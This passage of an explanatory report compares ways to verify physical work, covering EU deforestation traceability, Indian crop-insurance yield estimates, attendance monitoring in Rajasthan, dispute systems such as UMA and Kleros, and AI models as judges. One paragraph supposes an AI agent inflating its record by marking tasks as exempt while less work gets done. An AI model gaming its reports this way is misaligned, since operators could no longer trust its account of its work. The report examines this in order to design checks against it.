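3. The company, or a service it hires, usually compares the plots with satellite images and a map of forest as it stood in 2020.
4. National authorities inspect a share of companies each year: 1% for products from low-risk countries, 3% for standard risk and 9% for high risk.

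After several postponements, the rules apply from 30 December 2026 to large and medium-sized companies and to some firms already covered by EU timber rules. Most micro and small enterprises have until 30 June 2027. *EU deforestation deadline puts coffee traceability to the test* (Mercer, 2026) points out that the earlier date can still affect a small producer abroad if a larger European buyer asks for records. A simplified procedure lets the smallest producers in low-risk countries file once and give a postal address instead of coordinates, but a postal address can't be checked against satellite images.

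At those inspection rates, penalties have to be high to deter cheating. If faking costs almost nothing and inspectors catch every fake they inspect, the penalty must be more than 32 times the gain when the chance of inspection is 3%, and more than 99 times when it is 1%. The regulation requires a maximum fine of at least 4% of a company's annual EU turnover, which may be enough to deter one bad shipment but not a firm that cheats on most of its trade.

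The dispute over smallholders is about the opposite error, in which a compliant farm looks deforested. The EU's 2020 map classifies some long-established farms with trees on them as forest, which makes them look newly cleared. The map has no legal force, so a mismatch with it doesn't prove a breach, but a buyer might still act on it.

When few farms have cleared forest, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of 10,000 farms cleared forest after 2020, and that the comparison flags 90% of those farms and 10% of the others. It would flag 90 farms that cleared forest and 990 that didn't, or eleven false alarms for every correct flag. Visits could show that the 990 hadn't cleared forest, but a buyer who can get coffee elsewhere may find it cheaper to drop all 1,080.

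Recording small plots as single points may make this worse. Software that checks a point has to assume how far the farm extends. If it draws a four-hectare circle, with a radius of about 113 metres, it will judge a one-hectare farm partly on three hectares of other people's land. An outline would avoid this, but somebody has to walk the boundary to map it.

FoodNavigator's *Will the EUDR block smallholder farms from Europe?* (2026) reports a widespread belief that smallholders, especially in Asia, will lose access to the European market. The International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Smallholders and the European Union Deforestation Regulation* examines their difficulties in complying and ways to keep them in the supply chain. By contrast, SCS Global Services' *EUDR 2026* (2026) says that compliance costs are down 75%, though SCS sells certification services. Nobody can count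 how many honest farmers the rules shut out until the rules apply. Authorities could then find out by visiting a random sample of the farms that buyers have dropped.

### Satellites and sickles in Indian crop insurance

Layering sends doubtful cases to a better check, but India's national crop insurance scheme, PMFBY, mostly averages two estimates instead. By late August 2026, it had insured about 24 million farmers for the 2026 monsoon season. It pays all insured growers of a crop in an area, typically a village, according to the area's average yield.

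The older estimate comes from crop-cutting experiments. Officials choose fields at random, mark out a small plot in each, then harvest and weigh the crop. An area usually needs 8 to 24 experiments for each crop, and India carries out more than a million a year. The newer estimate, which began in 2023, comes from satellite images, weather data and computer models. According to PMFBY (2023), combining the two is meant to gradually reduce reliance on the manual system. The modelled yield started with a weight of at least 30%, and some states now give it 50%, as the Press Information Bureau reports. The central state of Madhya Pradesh went straight to 100%.

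If $w$ is the weight on the modelled yield $Y_m$ and $Y_c$ is the yield from crop cutting, the payout per hectare is

$$\frac{T - \left[wY_m + (1-w)Y_c\right]}{T} \times S$$

where $T$ is a threshold based on past yields and $S$ is the sum insured. There is no payout if the blended yield is above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 kg per hectare, crop cutting gives 700, the model gives 900, and the sum insured is 42,000 rupees:

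| Weight on the model | Blended yield (kg per hectare) | Payout per hectare (rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 700 | 12,600 |
| 30% | 760 | 10,080 |
| 50% | 800 | 8,400 |
| 100% | 900 | 4,200 |

Blending reduces the effect of an error without identifying it. If the true yield was 900 because someone manipulated the crop cutting, a 30% weight still results in an overpayment of 5,880 rupees per hectare. If the true yield was 700, the same weight results in an underpayment of 2,520 rupees. Under a layered check, a 200 kg gap would instead be a reason to send somebody else to the fields.

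The scheme has some layered checks. Under rules from PMFBY (2023), insurers can send a witness to the crop cutting and have two hours to complain through an app. If the crop cuts are missing, inadequate or disputed, a modelled yield can replace them. But the timetable for disputing yields names only insurers and state governments, not farmers, who have a separate complaints helpline. That may partly explain why, according to a government reply to the Parliament of India, nobody had reported a dispute over the 2023 monsoon season.

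Farmers did later protest over low payouts in several districts of Madhya Pradesh in 2024–25, according to Down To Earth's *Beyond the lens* (2026). Between 2018 and 2024, monsoon-season payouts in three of the state's districts fell by 75%, from about 2.18 billion rupees to 552 million. Winter payouts fell by 92%. Better harvests may explain part of the drop, and the figures start well before the switch to satellites.

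Mahaur and Khurana (2026), in *Implementation of Yield Estimation System based on Technology (YES-TECH) in Madhya Pradesh*, interviewed about 50 farmers in the three districts, as well as officials and insurers. Many large soybean growers wanted the old method back. Smallholders said these growers had used connections to get inflated payouts under it, and district officials agreed that people had reported false yields. Mahaur and Khurana favour the satellites, but their evidence is mostly testimony from people with a stake in the outcome, including insurers, who benefit from lower payouts.

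The old false reports could be reducing payouts now, even if the satellites are accurate. Suppose earlier reports understated every yield by 20%, so that a threshold that should be 1,000 kg is only 800 kg. In a year with a true yield of 750 kg, the loss should be 25%. Another report understated by 20% would put the yield at 600 kg and still give a 25% loss, but an accurate satellite estimate of 750 kg gives a loss of only 6%. Farmers who never cheated lose out too, since the threshold applies to the whole area. Mahaur and Khurana suggest using an "ideal yield" for now instead.

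Errors can also pass from one method to the other. Madhya Pradesh's model for the monsoon season is a machine-learning model that was trained partly on past crop cuts, so some of the false reports may have skewed its estimates. The state's model for winter wheat is based on how much sunlight the plants absorb and doesn't depend on past yields, so it would be a better check on the officials who cut the crops.

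Satellites can also miss crop losses. Local officials confirmed that some soybean fields looked ready for harvest but had empty pods. Field agents record the crop's condition at about 131,000 points in the state, including its height, leaves and soil moisture, but an agent who records only those things could also miss an empty pod. District officials added that the visits sometimes become a way of meeting targets. A better test would be for an outside team to harvest a few random plots in each district, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated some of the auditors' readings.

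### Cameras for teachers and time clocks for nurses

Even layers with independent errors can fail if the person responsible for acting on the result doesn't want to. Two experiments in the Udaipur district of Rajasthan, India, show how. In both, the charity Seva Mandir monitored whether people came to work, using tamper-resistant devices.

Seva Mandir ran village schools with one teacher each, and on a first visit in August 2003 about 44% of the teachers were absent. In September, it gave cameras to 57 randomly chosen schools and left 56 under the usual rules. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. A day counted as worked if the photos were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. Teachers with cameras earned 500 rupees a month, plus 50 for each day they worked beyond the tenth. The others earned a flat 1,000 rupees a month.

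In *Incentives Work*, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2011) had a separate team visit every school unannounced about once a month. Over 30 months, the visitors found that 21% of the teachers with cameras were absent, compared with 42% of those without. After a year, pupils in the camera schools scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests.

The visits also let the researchers check the photos. The two agreed on 80% of the 1,337 days that had both. On 13% of days, the visitors found the school open but the photos didn't qualify, often because they were less than five hours apart. On 7%, the photos qualified but the visitors found the school closed. In most of those cases, the teacher was absent in the middle of the day, which two photos can't show.

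Seva Mandir then tried something similar with government nurses. In village health centres with a single nurse, the nurse had to stamp a register three times every Monday, using a locked machine that printed the date and time. A nurse absent for more than half of the monitored days would lose pay, and one who did it again the next month would face suspension. Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008), in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, measured the effect with surprise visits:

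| | Monitored | Not monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers present, over 30 months | 79% | 58% |
| Nurses present on Mondays, May to October 2006 | 59% | 30% |
| Nurses present on Mondays, November 2006 to June 2007 | 43% | 43% |

The monitoring nearly doubled the nurses' attendance at first, but then the effect disappeared. Official records showed more "exempt days", when a nurse was supposedly doing other official work, and more "machine problems", but no rise in absences. Banerjee and colleagues confirmed that the number of official meetings had not gone up. The extra exemptions were for work nobody could verify, such as village surveys, and the local health administration had either granted them or let them pass. Some of the machines looked as though someone had thrown them against a wall. A nurse with a broken machine escaped monitoring until she met the person who was supposed to replace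 it.

The teachers' scheme also covered faulty equipment. If a teacher phoned within 48 hours to report a broken camera, Seva Mandir sent someone with a new one and credited the teacher for the missing day. But Seva Mandir employed the teachers, reviewed the photos and paid the wages, so nobody else could excuse an absence. With the nurses, it could only pass the records to an administration that the nurses were pressing to end the scheme. The difference in pay may also have mattered, since teachers gained 50 rupees for each extra day, while a nurse who turned up half the time lost nothing.

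An agent could also exploit exemptions without breaking anything. If it can mark a task as "delayed by weather" or "sensor offline", and such tasks don't count against it, its record may improve while less work gets done. The operator should cap exemptions, count them separately for each agent, and send people to check a random sample of the exempt tasks. Someone who doesn't depend on the agent's success rate should make the final decision on which excuses are valid.

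## Dispute systems: accept the claim unless someone challenges it

In a layered check, the operator pays for a verdict on every task, including the many that nobody doubts. A dispute system avoids that expense by accepting a claim unless someone challenges it within a set time. If someone does, a third party decides who is right. This is cheap when challenges are rare, but it depends on someone noticing false claims.

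### From claim to payout

For a planted field, a dispute system could work like this:

1. The operator puts the payment in escrow and publishes the terms, including what counts as planted, the size of the bond and the time allowed for challenges.
2. Whoever backs the agent's claim files it and deposits the bond.
3. If nobody objects before the challenge window closes, the claimant receives the payment and gets the bond back.
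4. A challenger has to deposit a bond too, which discourages people from challenging honest claims in the hope of a settlement.
5. A body of voters, a jury or an arbitrator decides.
6. The winner gets their own bond back and some or all of the loser's.

UMA, a blockchain service that Polymarket uses to settle bets, accepts a claim unless someone challenges it. Its customers set challenge windows of two hours to two days, according to UMA's *FAQs*, and a successful challenger receives half of the loser's bond.

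If a dispute goes to a vote, people who have deposited UMA's own tokens decide it, with one vote per token. They have 24 hours to submit secret votes and another 24 hours to reveal them. An answer wins if it gets at least 65% of all the deposited tokens. Otherwise the question goes to another round, so anyone with more than 35% could block a decision. Voters who back a losing answer or don't vote lose 0.1% of their deposit, which goes to the majority. The process usually takes two to four days.

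UMA reports that 99.8% of requests settle without a vote. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) reports that people dispute about 1.5% of proposed answers. The two figures may be compatible, because a Polymarket question goes to a vote only after a second challenge. Neither figure shows how many of the unchallenged answers were true.

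Kleros, another blockchain service, uses juries. Would-be jurors deposit Kleros's token in a "court" that handles one kind of case. Software draws the jurors at random, often three for a first hearing, and someone who has deposited twice as much is twice as likely to be chosen. The jurors read what both sides submitted, then vote. Those in the majority share the fee for the case, plus tokens that the minority jurors lose. The losing side can pay to appeal to a jury of twice the size plus one, so the jury grows from three jurors to seven, then fifteen.

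Credit cards come with a more familiar dispute system. A shopper whose parcel never arrives can complain to the bank that issued the card. Under the US Fair Credit Billing Act, the shopper must do so within 60 days after the bank sends the first statement showing the charge. The bank then has two billing cycles, up to a maximum of 90 days, to settle the dispute. The seller can respond with evidence, such as a delivery photo.

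| | UMA | Kleros | US credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can challenge | Anyone with a bond | Usually a party to the contract | The cardholder |
| What a challenger risks | The bond | Usually the jury's fee | Usually nothing |
| Who decides | Token holders, by size of deposit | Jurors drawn at random | The bank at first |
| Time to decide | 2 to 4 days | Set by each court, plus any appeals | Up to 90 days |

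Like DoorDash's customer, the shopper can check the claim for free, but a stranger who might check a field in Iowa can't.

### When nobody goes to look

For most of Polymarket's questions, checking an answer means reading the news. To check a physical task, somebody may have to travel. Suppose an inspection costs $i$, exposing a false claim earns $R$, and a share $\varphi$ of claims is false. Someone who inspects a random claim can expect a profit of

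$$\varphi R - i$$

which is negative when

$$\varphi < \frac{i}{R}$$

With $i$ = \$25 and $R$ = \$200, the threshold is 12.5%. If 100 of 1,000 claims are false, inspecting them all would cost \$25,000 and earn \$20,000. Nobody motivated by profit would do it, so all 100 false claims would get paid. Agents that finish 95% of their tasks have a failure rate of 5%, well below the threshold, so the operator would end up with 5% of tasks undone, the same as with no check.

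If enough claimants are willing to cheat, the share of false claims will tend to settle near the threshold at which inspections become profitable. Cheating gets riskier when the share rises above that threshold, because challengers start inspecting, and becomes safe again when the share falls below it and they stop. A bigger penalty for false claims doesn't change this threshold unless some of the money goes to the challenger.

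Raising $R$ to \$1,000 would lower the threshold to 2.5%, and raising it to \$2,500 would lower the threshold to 1%. But if challengers get half the bond, as with UMA, a reward of \$2,500 requires a bond of \$5,000. Few workers could deposit that much for a \$100 job, and those who could would have to trust the system not to reject honest work.

The operator could instead pay inspectors \$25 per visit to check a random sample of tasks, whether or not they find a false claim. Inspectors would then get paid even when false claims are rare, so the threshold would no longer matter. Suppose a task pays \$100, faking it costs \$5 and a cheat who gets caught loses a \$400 bond. If inspectors catch every fake they visit, cheating becomes unprofitable once they visit more than 19% of tasks, by the same reasoning as for tampering. Inspecting 19% of tasks costs an average of \$4.75 per task. Relying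 on volunteers costs nothing in advance, but if 12.5% of claims are false, the operator loses an average of \$12.50 per task.

Stored sensor data can help by showing challengers where to look. Suppose that comparing a claim with a planter's map or a satellite image costs \$0.50, and that the comparison flags 90% of false claims and 5% of true ones. A challenger who visits only the flagged fields breaks even when

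$$0.9\varphi \times 200 = 0.50 + 25\left[0.9\varphi + 0.05(1-\varphi)\right]$$

which gives a threshold of about 1.1%. This works only if challengers can get the data, so the claimant should have to deposit it with someone neutral when filing the claim. Otherwise a cheat could simply refuse to share it.

The length of the challenge window affects what evidence is available. Sentinel-2 passes every five days, so if clouds spoil half the images, a two-day window has only about a 20% chance of including a clear one. Corn usually takes at least a week to come up. A longer window would allow better evidence, but honest workers would wait longer to be paid.

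Dispute systems are therefore best suited to tasks where someone nearby cares about the result and will learn it anyway. For example, a neighbour whose land floods doesn't need a bounty to complain. If an undetected false claim would cost that person $L$ and a successful challenge would prevent the loss, the threshold falls to $i/(R+L)$. If they can see the result from their window, the threshold falls to zero.

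### Polymarket's disputed bets

Many people care how Polymarket's questions are answered, and its disputes show what happens when challengers do come forward. None of the cases below involved an AI agent's work. Some were about a question's wording and others about what had happened. In some, the voters had bet on the result.

In June and July 2025, UMA's token holders voted three times on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a suit before July. At a NATO summit, he had worn a dark jacket that some news outlets called a suit. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* puts trading volume in the market on this question at \$242 million. Anyone could look at the photographs, so the dispute was about what counts as a suit. About 93% of the voting power supported "No Suit Yet" in each of the first two votes and "No Suit" in the third.

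Those majorities are less decisive than they look, because the system penalises dissent. A voter who thought the jacket was a suit but expected most others to vote no had a financial reason to vote no as well. UMA and Kleros both rely on a focal point, an answer that people choose because they expect everyone else to choose it. Their designers hope that this answer will be the truth.

Oxford Law Blogs (2026) argues that disputes often have no focal point, because parties who could both see the right answer would settle without paying for a decision. This is a good argument against treating UMA's 99.8% as a sign that its votes are accurate, since voters get the hard questions that remain after the easy ones settle.

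A market on peace with Iran ran into similar trouble in June 2026. According to Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's \$345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, the terms required a "permanent" peace deal, but the parties had reached an interim one. Careful wording agreed in advance probably can't prevent every such dispute.

A more troubling case came in March 2025. Craig reports in DL News that a \$7 million market on a mineral deal between Ukraine and the United States resolved to yes although the two countries had no official agreement. Press reports said that one large token holder had cast about a quarter of the votes. That isn't enough to win a vote alone, but it could help convince other voters that the holder's side would win.

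*Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026) describes a case where this may have happened. People had bet about \$12 million on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. Trump said they had talked, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. Although UMA's votes are secret at first, a voter with roughly 10% of the voting power announced a "Yes" vote in an online discussion. The odds of "Yes" then rose as high as 96.5% without any fresh news. Polymarket later said there was no consensus among credible reports that the two had talked. Dozens of voters switched sides, and the market resolved to "No".

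Two of the voters had bet on "No", and both voted "No". Devor also examined a random sample of 50 Polymarket questions that UMA's voters had decided. In 36 of them, at least one voter had a bet, and those votes always matched the bets. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, replied that the conflicted votes had not changed any outcome.

*Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that a Wall Street Journal analysis linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. According to The Defiant, the newspaper found a voter with a stake in only about one in five disputes, a much smaller share than Devor's 36 out of 50. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, so the two analyses probably linked voters to bets in different ways. The newspaper also found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputed markets.

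Someone who believes the answer is no would both bet and vote that way, so votes that match bets don't prove dishonesty. But the penalties are too small to rule out dishonesty, although Polymarket told Devor that they strongly discourage voting against a verifiable outcome. A voter with \$100,000 in tokens loses only \$100 for voting with the minority, and even a modest bet could be worth more than that.

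UMA's main defence is that a corrupt decision would destroy the value of its token, which voters can't withdraw for a week. In May 2026 all the tokens were worth about \$46 million, so that was the most voters could lose. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that the settlement process is open to manipulation.

The main rule change so far restricts who can propose answers. UMA's token holders approved it on 6 August 2025, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. UMA says a proposer needs at least five proposals in the past six months and an accuracy above 95% to get on the approved list. Anyone can still file a dispute.

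UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that wrong proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month. This is a before-and-after comparison, so a change in the kinds of questions could have contributed to the drop. The number of votes still grew as Polymarket handled more questions. Devor counted 354 votes in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier.

The new rule reduces careless and premature proposals, but it doesn't address voters who have bet on the outcome or disputes over words like "permanent". An operator could keep a similar list of agents with good records, but should require a longer record, because an agent that gets only 80% of its claims right still has about a 33% chance of getting five out of five.

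### AI as the judge

An AI judge can decide in seconds, and it has no bets on the outcome unless someone gives it an account to bet with. UMA has built one that Kota says costs about half a cent per question. For a question that software can check online, that would make the inspection threshold negligible, because with a reward of \$200, checking would pay even if only one claim in 40,000 were false.

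In May 2026, Kota tested whether several AI models together make a better judge than one. Kota used 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market that settles its own bets, and treated Kalshi's decisions as the correct answers. Three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, received the same set of up to ten web sources for each question. Kota calls the OpenAI model GPT-5 Nano in the description and GPT-4o in the results.

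Individually, the models were right 81% to 82% of the time, while a vote weighted by their stated confidence was right 83.4%. If their errors had been independent, a simple majority vote should have reached about 91%, but the models tended to fail on the same questions. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong 77% of the time.

Kota also had the models read one another's arguments before giving a final answer, and accuracy dropped seven percentage points, to 76.1%. The models changed only 88 answers after reading the arguments, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. That net loss of two answers is too small to explain the drop, which Kota blames on persuasive but mistaken arguments. The models must have been doing worse before the debate began, for some other reason.

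Agreement between the models was much more useful for deciding which questions to pass to people:

| Models' first answers | Questions | Majority answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| All agree, high average confidence | 563 | 97.9% |
| All agree, lower confidence | 415 | 75.4% |
| Two against one | 211 | 57.8% |

Kota proposes letting the models decide only the first group, 47% of the questions, and passing the rest to people. Kota set the confidence cutoff on the same questions it used to measure accuracy, so the results might be slightly worse on new ones. Nobody challenges obvious claims, so the judge in a dispute system would also get harder questions and would probably have to pass more than half of them to people.

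The three models are weak by late 2026 standards, and newer ones would probably misread less, but better reasoning doesn't supply missing evidence. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* in a particular season. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned it, and all three models answered no. They had no "cannot tell" option. A judge of physical tasks could make the same mistake about a field that nobody had photographed.

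Caldarelli (2025) reviews research and existing services in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* and reaches a similar conclusion. AI can flag unusual data, extract facts from text and track how reliable a source has been, but it still depends on inputs it can't verify.

Filtering also has limits, because it can suppress correct readings. Caldarelli discusses price feeds that average readings over time to reduce the effect of brief spikes, and notes that an outlier isn't necessarily wrong. Averaging would have softened the jump at the Paris weather station. But if a pipe bursts in a greenhouse, the one soil sensor that suddenly reads "soaked" may be the only correct one.

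### AgentCity and ERC-8004

Two projects set out rules for checking agents' work in particular. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose an economy in which agents belonging to different people bid for tasks and blockchain contracts enforce the rules. Before anyone evaluates a task, the agent has to submit a cryptographic fingerprint of its activity log, so that it can't rewrite the log afterwards. Verification then takes one of three forms:

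- If a task has one correct output, software compares fingerprints.
- For a high-value task, several agents do the work independently, and the system looks for agreement.
- If the output is contested, people decide.

The first two methods suit physical work badly. A planted field has no fingerprint to compare with a correct one, and having three agents plant the same field would ruin it. People would therefore have to settle almost any serious doubt about a physical task.

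AgentCity has stricter rules than UMA for the people who decide disputes. At least five adjudicators must take part, none may have ties to an agent in the case, and penalties fall on the agent's human owner. The rule against ties would exclude voters with bets, provided that somebody checks who the adjudicators are. Ruan and Zhang describe an experiment in a simulated economy of 50 to 1,000 agents, so it can't show how well the system would handle physical work. Their description doesn't yet name the main AI model.

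ERC-8004, a standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, defines three public registers for agents' identities, customer feedback, and validation. To have work validated, the agent's owner or someone they authorise names a validator and submits a link to the evidence. The validator replies with a score from 0 to 100. It might repeat a computation or check a cryptographic proof, and it could also send someone to inspect a field in person.

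ERC-8004 leaves others to set rewards and penalties for validators. It also lets the agent's side choose the validator, much as factories in Gujarat chose their auditors, so a careful customer would ignore scores from any validator they hadn't approved beforehand. The standard specifies how to record a verdict but includes no test of whether verdicts are right, for physical work or any other kind.

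### A jury that never visits the field

An objection to most of these systems is that jurors judge the evidence submitted to them but don't observe anything new. Suppose the worker submits a photograph of a planted field and the challenger submits one of bare soil. Either picture could show a different field or come from an image generator. Seven jurors may examine the files more carefully than three would, but they have no additional evidence about the field.

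Paying jurors for agreeing with the majority makes this worse. A juror who drove to the field at their own expense and found it bare would lose tokens for voting correctly if the other jurors believed the worker's photograph.

One reply is that the challenger supplies the observation. The two sides want opposite verdicts, so each has a reason to find evidence that the other would leave out, and the jury only has to decide which evidence is better. Courts usually work this way, and judges rarely visit the scene. Some disputes, such as whether a paint job is neat enough, mainly need judgement anyway.

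The reply is sound if challengers go and look, and if they can expect to win when they are right. Suppose the jury sides with a correct challenger in a share $a$ of cases, and a challenger who loses forfeits a bond $D$. The threshold for inspecting becomes

$$\frac{i}{aR-(1-a)D}$$

With $i$ = \$25, $R$ = \$200 and $D$ = \$400, the share of claims that must be false for inspecting to pay rises from 12.5% with a perfect jury to 18% if the jury is right 90% of the time, and to 31% if it is right 80% of the time. If correct challengers win only two-thirds of their cases, inspecting never pays, however many claims are false. A jury that can't tell a real photograph from a fake one therefore discourages people from inspecting, in addition to deciding some cases wrongly.

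A better remedy is to let the jury send an inspector neither side chose, and make the loser pay for the visit. If people challenge 2% of 10,000 claims and each visit costs \$60, the visits cost \$12,000 in total, or \$1.20 per claim. The inspector would still have to get there before the evidence disappears.

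## Choosing a check for a given task

To choose between checks, an operator can add up three costs per task: the price of the check, the losses from undone work that it passes, and the losses from finished work that it rejects. A \$60 inspection makes sense if an unplanted field would cost the operator \$20,000, but not for a takeaway meal.

As before, $p$ is the share of tasks that agents finish, $f$ the share of unfinished tasks that the check passes, and $s$ the share of finished tasks that it passes. If the check costs $C$, a false pass costs $L$ and a wrong rejection costs $W$, the expected cost per task is

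$$C + (1-p)\,f\,L + p\,(1-s)\,W$$

Suppose agents finish 95% of their tasks, a false pass costs \$2,000, and a wrong rejection costs \$1,000. A sensor costs \$1 per check, passes 30% of unfinished tasks, and rejects 2% of finished ones. A person costs \$60 per check, passes 5% of unfinished tasks, and rejects 5% of finished ones. These figures are illustrative, and the calculation assumes the sensor and the person err independently.

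| | Check | False passes | False fails | Total | Total if $L$ is \$20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | \$0 | \$100.00 | \$0 | \$100.00 | \$1,000.00 |
| Sensor alone | \$1.00 | \$30.00 | \$19.00 | \$50.00 | \$320.00 |
| Person alone | \$60.00 | \$5.00 | \$47.50 | \$112.50 | \$157.50 |
| Sensor, with a person reviewing its rejections | \$4.24 | \$33.50 | \$0.95 | \$38.69 | \$340.19 |

In the last row, the sensor rejects 5.4% of all tasks, so the reviews cost an average of \$3.24 per task. A finished task now fails only if both the sensor and the person wrongly reject it, which happens 0.1% of the time. But the person also passes 5% of the undone tasks that the sensor had caught, which raises the false-pass rate from 30% to 33.5%.

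At \$2,000 per false pass, the sensor with human review is cheapest. Sending a person to every task costs more than not checking at all, because the \$60 fee and \$47.50 in wrong rejections exceed the \$95 saved on false passes. At \$20,000, the person is the cheapest of the three checks, and reviewing the sensor's rejections costs more than accepting them. The switch comes at about \$7,200.

For expensive mistakes, the operator could instead send the person to check the tasks that the sensor passes, and pay only if both agree. With $L$ at \$20,000, that costs about \$138 per task. If the person is fooled only by tasks that also fool the sensor, the cost rises to about \$173, more than using the person alone. Shared failures do happen. According to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*, three internal sensors on one delivery robot failed at the same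 time before it crashed into a bus shelter.

### How the methods compare

The price and error rates depend on the method:

| Method | Cost | Resistance to tampering | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine records | Low per task once the machine has sensors | Weak if the agent or its operator holds the only copy. A signature protects the file but not the scene | Very good, but each machine needs its own sensors |
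| Satellites | Often free images, plus analysis and reference data | Strong against editing, weak if the claimant chooses the plot | Very good for large, lasting changes, and poor for small, brief or indoor ones |
| Hired witnesses | Offers of \$10 to \$25 online, and more for remote places | Weak if the agent picks and pays them, better with random choice and repeat visits | Limited by travel and by who lives nearby |
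| Auditors | High, about \$900 per factory in Gujarat's experiment | Poor if the audited firm pays, good with central payment and re-checks | Samples only, for most operators |
| Layered checks | Between a sensor and a person, depending on how many cases are doubtful | Good if the layers share no weakness and some visits are random | Good, though visits grow with the number of tasks |
| Dispute systems | Almost nothing for unchallenged claims | Weak if nobody looks, or if the voters have a stake | Good where someone affected can see the result |

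The formula needs care with two of these methods. A sensor's price per check is low only if the operator runs enough checks to pass the break-even point. In a dispute system, the false-pass rate can approach 100% when false claims are too rare for challengers to profit from inspecting.

### A robot's parcel drop

When a robot delivers a parcel, the claim to verify is that the right parcel is at the right door. The best single check is probably the robot's own record of its position and compartment weight when it released the parcel. The record costs very little and doesn't depend on anyone remembering to scan a label.

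Scans by human carriers can be very unreliable. In December 2025, auditors from the US Postal Service's Office of Inspector General (USPS OIG) picked 30 packages that were still inside a post office in White Plains, New York. USPS OIG's *White Plains Main Post Office, White Plains, NY* (2026) reports that staff had already scanned 18 of them as delivered. That is a false-pass rate of 60%, but the packages weren't a random sample, and the auditors had chosen this office partly because of customer complaints.

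Recording the position of each scan wouldn't necessarily have caught these errors. Staff had marked 17 of the 18 packages as delivered to a PO box, and a post office is a normal place for that kind of scan. To catch such errors, the software also has to compare the scan with the address on the parcel.

Location data can also be missing. USPS OIG's *Package Delivery Scanning* (2017) examined 25.5 million scans from late 2016 that carriers had made between 7 p.m. and the start of their rounds the next morning. About 1.9 million were improper scans at the carriers' own offices, but another 8.3 million had no location data, so the auditors couldn't judge them. Most of those came from older scanners without GPS. The other 2.3 million came from scanners with GPS, and the auditors attributed their missing data mainly to obstructed signals.

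A rough calculation justifies spending only a little to check a robot's delivery. PYMNTS's *Physical AI’s Biggest Challenge Is the Last 50 Feet* reports that Serve's sidewalk robots complete 99.8% of their deliveries, but doesn't explain what counts as complete. USPS OIG's *Package Theft in the United States* (2025) cites estimates of \$50 to \$204 for the average stolen package. If each incomplete delivery lost \$204, the average loss without a check would be 41 cents per delivery, so a check that costs more than that can't pay for itself. A more recent survey, reported by Chain Store Age, implies an average of about \$56 per stolen package, which would lower the limit to 11 cents.

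False reports of failure could easily cost more than the failures themselves. *U.S. Postal Service*, from the US Government Accountability Office, mentions a week in 2018 when 0.73% of items delivered in one postal district had no delivery scan. If robots' records had gaps that often, and a shop automatically replaced every \$204 parcel without a record, it would spend about \$1.49 per delivery to avoid a loss of at most 41 cents.

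The robot's record also misses some failures. Serve's robots can't climb stairs, so a parcel may end up at the bottom of them, and a thief may take it after a successful delivery. The operator can learn of both problems at almost no cost by sending the customer a message with a photograph and allowing a day or two for complaints. A complaint doesn't prove that the delivery failed, because it's often unclear whether a missing package was stolen, never delivered or the subject of a false claim. For valuable parcels, the operator could use a compartment that opens only with a code sent to the customer.

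### An autonomous spraying job

For a spraying job, the claim to verify is that the right chemical reached the whole field at the right rate and none went elsewhere. The sprayer's own map is the best single check of where the machine went and how much liquid it released, but it doesn't show what was in the tank or where the droplets landed.

Sprayers101's *Exploring the Accuracy of Drone-Applied Herbicide Treatments* gives an idea of how large the second gap can be. In September 2025, researchers used two models of drone to spray wheat stubble in Ontario with a weedkiller that kills most plants. They calculated the planned area from the length, spacing and number of passes. Later they photographed the field from the air and traced the area where plants had died. In the main comparison of the two drones, the dead area was larger than planned in every treatment, by 36% on average. At that rate,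 a strip planned to be 40 metres wide would be about 54 metres wide.

The researchers tried each setting only once. They also used a high dose so that even a few stray droplets would leave a mark, and the high dose probably exaggerated the width. But a map based on the planned spacing would have left out all the extra area.

A log can still help the operator decide which jobs to examine. In another trial, Sprayers101's *Rotary-Wing Drone Spray Coverage and Drift in Field Corn* found about 73% more drift when a drone flew faster and applied less liquid per acre. Drift also rose by about three quarters in a field with more wind. The operator can get the speed from the drone's log and the wind from a nearby weather station.

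Sampling cards placed in the field and beyond its downwind edge can cover the gap. Washington State University's *Optimizing Autonomous Sprayers for Washington Orchards* describes a test that used such cards and a fluorescent tracer to measure where an autonomous orchard sprayer's liquid landed. The sprayer did well, so cards can also show that a machine sprayed correctly. The operator should have someone independent place the cards on fast or windy jobs and on a random selection of the others. A sample from the tank would show which chemical the machine used.

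None of these trials gives a false-pass rate for spray logs, but the operator can still estimate how much a detection must save to justify the price of the cards. Suppose the cards cost \$60 per job, harmful drift happens on 2% of jobs, and the cards detect 90% of it. They are worth using if each detection saves more than about \$3,300. Since the cards can't undo the damage, the saving has to come from steps such as compensating a neighbour quickly or fixing the sprayer before it reaches the next field.

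### Coffee from land without recent deforestation

A buyer who needs coffee that complies with the EU's rules has to establish that nobody cleared forest after 2020 from the plot where it was grown. Satellite images are the best single check, because a visitor in 2026 can't see what was growing there in 2020. How well they work depends heavily on the forest map the software compares them with.

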